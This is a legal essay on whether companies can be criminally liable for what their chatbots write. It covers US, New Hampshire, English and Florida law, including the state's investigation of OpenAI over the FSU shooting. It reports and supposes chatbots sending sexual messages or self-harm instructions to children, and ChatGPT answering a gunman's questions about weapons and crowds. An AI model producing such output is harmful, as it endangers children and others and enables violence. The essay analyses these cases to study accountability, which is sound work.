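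The total ban on companion chatbots for minors is harder to defend than the sexual offence. It would stop a 17-year-old from using a bot that produces no sexual content, even if a parent gave permission. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have their own free speech rights and *Ginsberg* covers only sexual material.

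The committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, and Hawley demanded an immediate vote of the full Senate. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that several bipartisan AI safety bills still lacked the support to reach the floor. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that by mid-November Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin had got a different child-safety measure into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. That measure would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. The GUARD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

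### New Hampshire's offence

New Hampshire already has a comparable crime. Its *HB143* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, added chatbots to the state's offence of endangering a child's welfare and gave injured people a right to sue. The ABA Journal reports that it covers, among other things, chatbots that facilitate, encourage, offer or solicit sexually explicit conduct.

The law would probably not cover the operator in either version of the test scenario. According to the law firm Orrick, the operator must "knowingly direct a communication to a child", which raises the same problem as section 1470. Orrick also says the law applies to services whose "sole purpose" is open-ended AI conversation. That describes a companion app, but perhaps not a social network with a built-in chatbot.

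Other states have mostly preferred civil penalties. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm, and its attorney general enforces the ban in civil court. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, but its *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that only a few proposed criminal liability. The most severe was a Tennessee proposal for a Class A felony, which normally carries at least 15 years in prison.

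### What a constitutional offence could look like

If chatbot output is speech, an offence of sending a child harmful text would probably fail under *Smith* if it required no mental element about the text's content. Requiring recklessness about a known risk is the safest alternative. For sexual material, a legislature could try the "reason to know" standard from *Ginsberg*, which would also cover an operator that missed an obvious risk. For self-harm content, that standard would be legally risky after *Counterman*.

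A careful operator in the no-knowledge version would not be guilty under any of these standards, but a legislature could regulate the chatbot's design instead. California requires companion operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop their bots from telling minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct, as JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* explains. This is a civil duty, and what counts as reasonable is open to argument. A duty to check ages before allowing sexual chat is more definite, and *Paxton* supports it.

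Such a duty might even support a strict liability offence. Smith could not be sure of obeying the ordinance without reading every book in his shop, whereas an operator can easily find out whether it has installed an age check. It can comply without suppressing any conversation that adults are entitled to have. The offence would punish the operator for letting the 13-year-old in, regardless of what the bot then wrote. It would not cover self-harm instructions sent to a child whom the check had wrongly passed as an adult.

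## From Tesco v Nattrass to the 2026 senior manager test

Most English offences that might cover a chatbot's messages require that a person knew of the danger or at least had reason to suspect it. To convict the operator, the prosecutor must also show that this person's guilt counts as the company's. For decades this was nearly impossible when the company was large. It has been much easier since 29 June 2026, because a company now commits any offence that a senior manager commits within their authority. But a chatbot can still do great harm without any manager committing an offence.

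### The washing-powder offer

In September 1969, a poster in the window of a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, Cheshire, offered giant packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d, a shilling off the usual price. A pensioner called Thomas Coane could find only full-price packets and had to pay 3s 11d. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), an assistant had found no reduced packets on display the evening before and had filled the shelf with ordinary ones, without telling the branch manager, Mr Clement. His record book for that morning read "All special offers O.K.", but he had not checked the shelf.

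Misleading pricing was an offence under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 and required no guilty mind. A business had a defence if it proved that "another person" was to blame and that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco blamed Clement, and the magistrates accepted that it had trained and supervised him properly. They still convicted Tesco because they thought a company's own manager could not be "another person". The High Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that Tesco had delegated its duty to Clement and had to answer for his carelessness.

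The House of Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Reid reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that some of them act as the company itself. When such a person acts, "his mind which directs his acts is the mind of the company". He included the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers, as well as anyone to whom the board has given full discretion to run part of the business. Clement ran a shop with about 60 staff, but he took orders from a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director, who all ranked below the board. The law therefore treated him as another person, whose fault was not Tesco's.

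The identification doctrine is the common-law rule that only the acts and minds of those who direct a company count as the company's own. In *Nattrass*, it helped Tesco prove a defence. Courts also apply it when a prosecutor has to prove that a company had the mental element of an offence.

Tesco's opponents argued that the result favoured big employers over small shopkeepers. Lord Reid answered that Clement, the store manager, was the small shopkeeper's "opposite number" and could be prosecuted himself. Six weeks later, an MP complained that nobody had expected the Act to let a large firm escape "simply by blaming one of its managers", but the minister saw no need to change the Act (Hansard, 1971).

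Reid's answer requires someone like Clement, who was at fault and whom the authorities could charge. In the known-risk version of the test scenario, the tester who found the problem reported it and did nothing wrong. The person at fault is the head of product, who is much closer to the top of the company but may still be too junior to count as its directing mind.

### Whose knowledge a statute is about

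In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council took a more flexible approach. Two investment managers had used their firm's money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling the firm's board. New Zealand law required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew they held it, and the firm said its directors had not known.

Lord Hoffmann held that a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count under the particular statute. Here it was that of the person who had bought the shares with the firm's authority. Otherwise, a firm could avoid its duty by having a board that paid little attention. *Tesco v Brent*, in which the court counted a cashier's knowledge of a boy's age, rests on much the same idea.

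A prosecutor could use *Meridian* to argue that, when an offence concerns what a company publishes, the knowledge of whoever controls the output counts as the company's. But criminal courts have been cautious about this kind of argument. In *R v St Regis Paper* (2011), the technical manager of a paper mill had falsified pollution records. The Court of Appeal refused to treat his intention as the company's because it saw nothing in the regulations that required it to depart from *Nattrass*.

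### Barclays and the board that did not know

One striking application of the doctrine involved Barclays, which raised billions of pounds from investors, including Qatar, during the 2008 financial crisis. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud in England, alleged that the bank had agreed to pay Qatar secret extra fees. According to Red Lion Chambers, a set of barristers, the SFO called the advisory agreements behind those payments shams.

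It charged two Barclays companies and four executives, including the chief executive, John Varley. According to a ruling published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2018), it would also have charged the finance director, Chris Lucas, but for his poor health. In 2019 the courts found that Varley had no case to answer, and in 2020 a jury acquitted the other three executives.

By then the case against the bank had failed. Mr Justice Jay dismissed the charges in May 2018. Chambers and Partners' *Corporate criminal liability and the Barclays judgements* explains that, in his view, the executives had authority to negotiate the deal, but only the board or one of two committees could commit Barclays to it. In the High Court's *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018), Lord Justice Davis refused to reinstate the charges. He held that a directing mind must have full discretion to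 act independently of the board in the matter, according to *Corporate Prosecutions*, joint guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service and the SFO. Even a chief executive may therefore not be the directing mind for every purpose.

The SFO's case was that the executives had hidden the truth from the board. On Davis's reasoning, this made it harder to convict the bank, because the people with the power to approve the deal did not know the truth. The same could happen with a chatbot if the board must approve every release and the head of product hides the test results from it. The company would be safer from prosecution than if the head of product had shared the results, even though hiding them is worse behaviour.

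The directing mind test in Tesco v Nattrass protects large operators more than small ones. A founder who writes the bot's instructions, reads the test results and releases it without asking anyone is plainly the company's directing mind. In a large operator with several product teams and a release committee, there may be nobody who both knew of the risk and had full discretion to act on it.

### Why English law does not add up what employees know

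Large companies also benefit from a rule against adding together what several employees knew or did to make up an offence. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had not done so, and the company had not fitted the warning lights its captains had asked for. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter. In *R v P & O European Ferries (Dover)* (1991), Mr Justice Turner accepted that a company could commit that crime, but he would not combine the faults of several people to make the company reckless. The prosecution failed because no one senior enough had been individually reckless.

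The Court of Appeal confirmed the rule in *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)*. The case arose from a 1997 crash at Southall, in west London, in which an express train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express was running with its automatic warning system switched off. The court held that the train company could be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence only if an identified person whose guilt counted as the company's was also guilty. Parliament has since replaced this rule for corporate manslaughter, but not for crimes in general.

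Suppose a tester at the chatbot's operator knows that the bot sometimes sends sexual messages, but believes that all its users are adults. An analyst knows that a tenth of its users are under 14, but has never seen a harmful message. The head of product knows neither fact. Between them, the staff know enough to conclude that the bot is sending sexual messages to children, but nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion, and English law does not treat the company as knowing it.

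There is a good reason for this rule, because a mental element is supposed to distinguish people who knew what they were doing from those who did not, and nobody here knew. But a company decides who sees its test results and its data on users' ages, and the rule rewards it for keeping them in separate departments, whether through carelessness or on legal advice. A legislature could address this by creating an offence based on how the company managed the risk.

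### From economic crimes to all crimes

Parliament first loosened the doctrine for economic crime. From 26 December 2023, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of certain offences, such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, if one of its senior managers committed them while acting within the scope of their authority. The section did not cover obscenity or offensive messages, so prosecutors could not use it against a company whose chatbot harmed a child.

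Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed that rule and replaced it with a similar one for every offence under the law of any part of the UK. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the section passed through Parliament unchanged and attracted few headlines.

The senior manager test applies to conduct after 29 June 2026. If the head of product released the bot in May, a prosecutor would have to point to something that person did after 29 June, such as approving an update in August while knowing about the test results.

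### Who is a senior manager

Section 250 defines a senior manager as any individual who plays a significant part in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) give the government's view that this includes directors and chief officers, but also people in strategic compliance roles, whatever their job title, pay or employment status. A head of safety who decides which risks a chatbot company will accept could therefore qualify, even if they manage few people.

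It is uncertain what counts as a "substantial" part of a business. The head of product at a company that sells only a companion app obviously runs one. The answer is less clear if a large technology company adds a companion bot to a messaging service and the bot's manager is in charge of 20 of the company's 50,000 employees. The government's notes relate "substantial" to the activity's importance to the business as a whole, so headcount alone does not decide the question. A feature central to the company's plans might count even if its team is small, but a minor experiment probably would not. In that case, the prosecutor would have to find someone more senior who also knew of the risk.

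The table compares the old rule, which still exists, with the new one. It assumes that each person has committed an offence in the course of their work.

| Person | Does their guilt count under the identification doctrine? | Does it count under section 250? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder who runs a five-person start-up | Yes | Yes |
| Chief executive who needs a committee's approval for the decision | Probably not, after *Barclays* | Probably |
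| Head of product at a companion-app company | Only if the board gave them full discretion | Very probably |
| Manager of a minor chatbot feature at a large company | No | Doubtful |
| Tester | No | No |

Mr Clement would probably not be a senior manager either, because his shop was one of several hundred.

### What counts as within a manager's authority

The manager must also have been acting within the "actual or apparent scope" of their authority. Actual authority is what the company has given them, and apparent authority is what an outsider would reasonably think they have. According to the government's notes, it is enough that the act was of a type the manager was authorised to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do, even if the company did not authorise the crime itself. The notes give the example of a finance chief who lies about the company's accounts. Releasing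 a chatbot is an ordinary part of a head of product's job, so prosecutors should seldom have trouble meeting this requirement.

Limits the company had placed on the manager's authority could still matter. *Taxi for “directing mind and will”! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026), a commentary by SMB, another London firm, doubts that apparent authority will solve the problem in *Barclays*, where the bank had clearly limited its executives' powers and told the other side about those limits. A chatbot operator might similarly point to a rule that only its safety committee may approve a release.

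If the head of product ignored that rule, the operator would argue that the manager had no authority to release the bot. The prosecutor could not rely on the child to show apparent authority, because the child had probably never heard of the head of product. The government's approach in the explanatory notes is better for the prosecution, since releasing products is the type of thing such a manager does. But explanatory notes are not law, and the courts have not yet decided the point.

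### No defence for a careful company

A company charged with failure to prevent fraud can defend itself by showing that it had good procedures, but section 250 has no such defence. The prosecutor also does not have to show that the crime was meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May point out that a firm could be guilty of a fraud in which its own manager stole from it. If the offender is senior enough, section 250 allows the punishment of an employer that did everything it could to prevent the offence, which Reid thought pointless.

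Good procedures can still persuade prosecutors not to bring a case. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, an effective compliance programme counts against prosecution, while ignored warnings and serious harm to victims count in favour of it. In the known-risk version, the company had a testing programme that worked, but the head of product overrode it. The company would argue that this was the isolated act of a rogue manager, since an isolated act also counts against prosecution. A prosecutor would ask whether anyone had tried to stop the release and what the company did when it found out.

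The guidance also treats an available civil or regulatory remedy as a factor against prosecution if that remedy is likely to work better. Prosecutors may therefore leave a case to Ofcom if it can act against the bot under the Online Safety Act, but they lose that reason not to prosecute if the bot falls outside the Act.

Prosecutors also cannot offer a company a deferred prosecution agreement for an obscenity offence. Under such an agreement, the prosecutor suspends the charges while the company meets agreed conditions, such as paying a penalty and improving its procedures. These agreements are available mainly for economic crimes, and Parliament did not extend the list of offences when it passed section 250. The prosecutor must therefore either take the company to court or drop the case. Slaughter and May expect this to make some prosecutors more cautious.

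The enforcement record is also a reason for caution. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) reported on 20 July 2026 that prosecutors had not brought any proceedings under section 196, more than two and a half years after it took effect. This may reflect the pace of corporate investigations more than the rule itself. The SFO charged Barclays in 2017 over events in 2008. At a similar pace, the first large cases under section 250 would be years away.

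### An American operator with a British user

Section 250 covers companies formed abroad, so an American operator is not exempt. There is an exception for foreign conduct, but only if all the conduct that makes up the offence takes place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence if it had done those things itself. According to the government's notes, the exception is there so that a foreign company is not guilty of something done wholly abroad merely because the manager who did it is, say, a British citizen.

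Suppose the head of product works in San Francisco and the child lives in Leeds. The operator could argue that the release, the servers and the manager were all in the US. The prosecutor would answer that the offence, publishing obscene messages, happened at least partly in Leeds, where the child received them. If a court agrees, the first condition is not met, so the exception does not apply.

Even if the court disagrees, the operator must meet the second condition. The prosecutor would cite *R v Perrin*, in which the Court of Appeal upheld an obscenity conviction without requiring that the main steps in publishing a web page took place in England. On that approach, the company would have committed the offence if it had done the same things itself. *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm O'Melveny, also describes the exception as hard for businesses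 with British customers to use.

A conviction would be harder to enforce than to obtain. American courts generally do not collect foreign criminal fines, so the threat is most serious for an operator with staff, property or revenue in the UK. The US would extradite the manager only for conduct that is also a serious crime there. Section 250 requires the manager to have committed an offence but does not mention a conviction, so prosecutors could presumably try the company without the manager, though they would still have to prove the manager's guilt.

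### The scenario under section 250

A chatbot cannot be the senior manager, however much of the operator's business it runs, because section 250 applies to an "individual", which means a human being. The senior manager must have committed a complete offence, including both its conduct and its mental element.

The no-knowledge version fails at this point because, although the operator's senior managers had authority to release the bot, none of them knew of the harm or foresaw it. Section 250 also leaves the rule against aggregation in place, because "a senior manager" must commit the offence. Prosecutors therefore could not combine what three managers each partly knew.

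The Obscene Publications Act is a partial exception, because a publisher who has not read the material can still be guilty if they had reasonable cause to suspect that it was obscene. If a senior manager had such cause, and a court held that the manager had personally published the obscene messages, the company would be guilty too.

In the known-risk version, the head of product had seen the test results, so the prosecutor would try to prove recklessness. The leading case is a 2003 House of Lords decision, also called *R v G*, about two boys aged 11 and 12 who set fire to some newspapers behind a shop. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords held that overlooking a risk, even an obvious one, is not recklessness, and quashed the convictions because the boys had not realised that the building might burn.

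Exactly what the head of product had read would matter. A report with transcripts of sexual messages and an estimate of a hundred such conversations per million would make awareness easy to prove. An executive summary that mentioned "minor content issues" might not, even if the full report was attached. Whether the risk was unreasonable would depend on the cost of reducing it. If a cheap filter could have stopped most of the messages, the head of product would have little to say in their defence.

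But recklessness is not enough for the offences of encouraging suicide or serious self-harm, or sexual communication with a child, and section 250 does not change what those offences require.

Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 is more promising. It covers anyone who sends a grossly offensive or indecent message over a public network, or "causes" one to be sent. The head of product arguably caused the bot's messages by releasing it, and was aware that some would be indecent. The defence would reply that Parliament meant someone who knows of a particular message, not someone who only expects that some messages will be indecent. No court has decided this point for a chatbot.

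The company might also be prosecuted under the Obscene Publications Act for the sexual messages. *Tesco v Brent* offers one argument for treating the head of product's suspicions as the company's. Section 250 is a more direct route to corporate liability if the court accepts that a manager who releases a bot publishes what it writes. The best argument for this is that the bot is a tool. Someone who programs a machine to post letters has posted them, even if they aren't there when it happens.

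### Can the manager be an accessory?

A prosecutor might try to avoid that question by treating the head of product as an accessory. In English law an accessory is guilty of the same offence as the main offender, so under section 250 the company would be guilty as well. But the American objection also applies in England, since the only other person in the conversation is the child.

The position changes if a user designed the bot. Suppose a user writes a persona to draw children into sexual conversations and shares it on the operator's app. If the user commits an offence through the bot, the head of product might be an accessory for leaving the persona up after learning what it was for. Under *R v Jogee* (2016), however, the prosecutor would have to show that the head of product intended to assist or encourage the crime. Foreseeing the crime is evidence of that intention but is not the same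 as it. A manager who ignored one complaint among thousands would probably be acquitted, but one who read the conversations and kept the persona because it was popular would be at much greater risk of conviction.

### How large is the reform?

Slaughter and May call section 250 "a wholesale change" to the common law on corporate guilt. The government's notes describe it as a new statutory route that leaves the identification doctrine in place. Slaughter and May's description is more accurate for large companies. Although the doctrine survives, prosecutors will seldom need it now that offences by a much larger group of managers can make a company guilty.

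The reform changes less for chatbots than this suggests. It solves the problem in *Barclays*, where the alleged wrongdoers were too junior in law to represent the bank. In the test scenario, the main difficulty is usually that no one has committed an offence. Where an offence requires intention, widening the group of managers who can make the company liable helps prosecutors only if one of them intended the harm, and managers at a company selling companionship will rarely have that intention.

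Section 250 could matter more if Parliament changed the offences. If releasing a chatbot while reckless about the risk of sexual messages to children were a crime, the head of product in the known-risk version would probably be guilty. Section 250 would then make the operator guilty too, without any special rule for companies. Convicting the operator in the no-knowledge version would still require a different kind of offence.

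## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI and US corporate crime

US federal law has long made companies guilty of crimes committed by employees far more junior than the senior managers whose crimes can make a company guilty in England. Florida is now conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exploring whether a company can be guilty because of what its chatbot wrote. The investigation concerns a mass shooting and an adult user, not harmful messages to a child. It still tests the law relevant to chatbot harms to children, because prosecutors have to find a guilty human behind text that a machine composed.

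### The investigation

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded several others. Schneider (2026) reports in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* that prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and intend to seek the death penalty. The evidence includes more than 200 AI messages. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says Ikner asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) adds that he asked how many victims it takes to get media attention.

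Uthmeier opened the criminal investigation on 21 April 2026. He said his prosecutors had told him that "if it was a person on the other end of that screen", they would be charging that person with murder (Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). He relies on a Florida law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out.

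According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on threats to others, self-harm and reporting crimes to the police. It also subpoenaed organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff for three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting. The charts could show who was in charge of what, but the records listed in the announcement do not include test results or internal emails, which would be better evidence of what those people knew.

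OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. The company also says it contacted the police about the account after the shooting.

The state later widened the investigation to include the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, and in June it filed a civil suit against OpenAI. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) described the criminal investigation as ongoing in September, and Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI by early December. Uthmeier won a full term in November, so a change of attorney general will not end the investigation. Ikner's trial is not due until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

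### What a principal must intend

Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out the mental element. Florida's standard jury instructions require a principal to have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and to have meant to help. A shop assistant who told Ikner which ammunition fitted his gun would not be guilty of murder unless the assistant meant to help him kill. If the assistant had also answered his questions about crowds and media attention, a jury could infer that intent from the whole conversation. But if no OpenAI employee read Ikner's conversation with the chatbot before the shooting, there is no employee whose intent a jury could infer from it.

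Uthmeier has said he is unsure whether OpenAI is criminally liable, and that he will look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The lawyer Michelle Ramsden (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers*, suggests that a developer could be criminally liable if it knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. That standard is too low if the charge is aiding and abetting. Just Security concludes from earlier American cases that even knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough.

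Manslaughter by culpable negligence might suit Florida's case better, because it requires reckless disregard for human life but no intent to help the gunman. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths, and OpenAI would say that Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine. OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, which has an exception for federal criminal law but not for state criminal law. Florida's best response would be to argue, as families do in civil suits, that ChatGPT wrote the replies itself.

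The theory that OpenAI was a principal is even less useful in the test scenario, because there is no human offender whom the operator could have helped.

### How a junior employee can make a company guilty

In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway that had secretly given a sugar company a discount on its published freight rates, which Congress had banned. The jury also convicted Fred Pomeroy, who was only an assistant traffic manager. The railway argued that punishing the company would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court replied that companies now did most of the country's business, and that giving them immunity would leave the government with little means of stopping abuses.

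The statute in that case expressly made a railway answerable for its agents' acts, but federal courts later applied the same approach to other crimes. Under respondeat superior, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within their role and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's rank does not matter, and the company is generally guilty even if it had forbidden the act. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. His managers had told him not to do this, and he admitted acting partly out of personal pique. A federal appeals court still upheld the company's conviction. In England, the purchasing agent would have been too junior to make the company guilty, as Mr Clement was in *Tesco v Nattrass*.

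*The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* (Hasnas, 2010) calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake, because criminal law is supposed to punish people for their own wrongdoing. Hilton supports his view, since it is hard to see what else the managers should have done short of dismissing the man. But a rule that excused any company with a written prohibition would reward companies for issuing instructions they did not expect anyone to follow.

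States can set their own rules, and many follow the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws. For most serious crimes, the Code allows a company to be convicted only if its board or a "high managerial agent" took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it. This is much closer to the new English test than the federal rule is. A murder case against OpenAI would depend on Florida's law, not the federal rule.

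Florida has charged a company with murder before. After a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Everglades in 1996, killing 110 people, state prosecutors charged SabreTech, a maintenance firm whose workers had packed the oxygen generators that started the fire. The charges included 110 counts of third-degree murder and 110 of manslaughter. The company pleaded no contest to one count of mishandling hazardous waste and agreed to donate $500,000. Respondeat superior makes it easy to attribute an employee's crime to the company, but a human agent must still have committed the crime, and the SabreTech prosecutors at least knew which workers had handled the generators.

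### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes combined several employees' knowledge, which English courts refuse to do. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than that sum. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but had not reported these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

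If, again, a tester knows about the sexual messages and an analyst knows that some users are under 14, an American court that followed *Bank of New England* could find that the company knew its chatbot was sending sexual messages to children.

Later courts have been wary of collective knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge by combining what separate, innocent employees knew. Even in *Bank of New England*, the court did not rely on collective knowledge alone. The offence had to be wilful, and combining what employees know can establish a further fact but not an intention that none of them had. The court also pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

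A prosecutor may have more success arguing wilful blindness. The Supreme Court's modern test comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Similarly, if an operator's first tests produced a string of sexual messages and an executive cancelled the remaining tests so that there would be no report, a jury could treat that executive as knowing what the report would have shown. An executive who never thought of testing the bot would be careless but not wilfully blind.

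### Executives convicted without proof of knowledge

Food and drug law goes further. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged drugs it bought from manufacturers. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, although the prosecution had not proved that he knew anything was wrong with them. The Court said Congress could put the risk on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

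In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied this responsible-officer doctrine to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse and written to Park about them. He consulted colleagues, who told him that a local manager was dealing with the problem. A later inspection found more evidence of rodents, and a jury convicted him. The Court held that prosecutors needed to prove only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined only $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

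This is the American rule that would most worry a chatbot executive in the no-knowledge version of the test scenario. However, it needs an underlying offence that does not require knowledge, and no federal statute seems to create a suitable one for companion chatbots. The food and drug statute covers medical devices, which can include software intended to treat or diagnose a disease. If an operator marketed its bot as a treatment for teenage depression without the required approval, its executives might be at risk. Their crime would be distributing an unlawful device, regardless of what the bot wrote to any child. The statute would not normally cover a bot sold as a friend.

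Congress extended criminal liability to responsible corporate officers in the Clean Water Act and could do the same in a chatbot law. This would be safest for an offence such as operating without an age check.

### What decided earlier prosecutions

The earlier cases depended on evidence of what particular people knew and did, and often on how much of it the judge let the jury see. At Ford's trial over the Pinto, the judge excluded most of the company's internal documents because they concerned earlier model years. Indiana had only recently extended its reckless homicide law to cover the conduct at issue, so the jury had to decide whether Ford had been reckless in failing to issue a warning or recall during the 41 days before the crash, rather than in designing the car years earlier. A prosecutor with a damning test report could face a similar problem if the operator had since replaced the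 model tested.

The case against Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, was stronger because its staff had edited the advertisements, removing explicit references to sex for money before publishing them. They also coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators, and capped the number of reports they sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified. A jury convicted three other officers, but convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of a money-laundering offence.

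FedEx, by contrast, treated suspect online pharmacies like its other customers. Prosecutors alleged that it kept delivering their drugs after repeated official warnings, and even after some pharmacy owners were arrested. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. They gave no reason, but the judge had just asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop serving any pharmacy.

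Based on what Florida has made public, OpenAI looks much more like FedEx. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and nothing suggests that OpenAI tailored it to gunmen. The company may face more legal risk over a shooting in British Columbia that killed eight people in February 2026. Michigan Public cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account, and that alarmed staff considered telling the police before the company decided not to. That would show that people at OpenAI knew about a particular user, but not that they wanted to help that user.

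A companion-app operator would look more like Backpage if its staff rewrote a persona to get sexual messages past their own filter, or told users how to do so, but not if it merely left a poor filter in place.

In the Tempe case, prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they would not charge Uber, the company behind the self-driving car. Eight months later, federal accident investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and found that its software had not been designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Those findings might not have been enough for a conviction, but they suggest that a prosecutor who looks mainly at the person at the controls may miss the company decisions that made the accident likely. A companion chatbot has no human operator, so prosecutors would have only the company's decisions to investigate.

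### The scenario under existing American law

In the known-risk version, the easy part is attributing the head of product's conduct to the company. The head of product released the bot as part of the job and for the company's benefit, so respondeat superior applies. Even in a state that follows the Model Penal Code, the head of product would probably be senior enough for that conduct to count as the company's.

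The prosecutor would then need an offence that the head of product had committed. Florida has a minor offence of exposing another person to injury through culpable negligence, which might cover the self-harm instructions. The defence would say that one harmful conversation in 10,000 does not make serious injury "likely", as Florida's definition of culpable negligence requires. The prosecutor would reply that serious injury is likely when the company expects a million conversations. Florida's felony of child abuse includes an intentional act that "could reasonably be expected" to injure a child physically or mentally. A court might accept that releasing the bot was such an act, but it might well decide that the legislature had in mind acts directed at a particular child. Either charge would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

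In the version of the case where no employee has any of the relevant knowledge, prosecutors cannot use respondeat superior to attribute knowledge to the company. The collective knowledge doctrine does not help either, because there are no pieces of knowledge to combine. Wilful blindness also fails, because there was nothing for anyone to deliberately ignore. Only something like the responsible-officer doctrine could lead to a conviction, but there is no statute under which to apply it.

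### Treating the chatbot as an employee

In September 2026, Uthmeier called for a law under which a company could be guilty when its AI product "participates" in a crime. According to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), the law would cover companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and suspension of business in Florida. The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027.

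The Capitolist notes that Uthmeier's office did not specify what knowledge or intent a prosecutor would have to prove. The meaning of "participates in a crime" matters just as much. If a human must have committed the crime, the law would cover the shooting but not the test scenario. If the bot only has to do something that would be a crime for a person, the law could reach the operator in both cases.

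Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, makes a proposal of the second kind in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He argues that the law should treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. Respondeat superior would then apply as usual. His main argument is that if a company is liable for what its human staff do but not for what its software does, it has an incentive to replace staff with software to reduce its legal risk.

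That argument is persuasive for a companion app. If the operator paid people to play the characters, and one of those people spent weeks sending sexual messages to a 13-year-old, the company could be guilty even if it had forbidden such messages. It seems odd that automating the job should remove the liability.

The proposal is harder to apply to the mental element. A human employee who read that the child was in seventh grade would know roughly the child's age. Diamantis's earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), suggests looking at the function information serves in a company's systems. On that approach, if the bot starts offering help with seventh-grade homework, a court might say the company knows the child's age. But some offences require a motive such as sexual gratification, and nothing in a language model clearly functions as such a motive.

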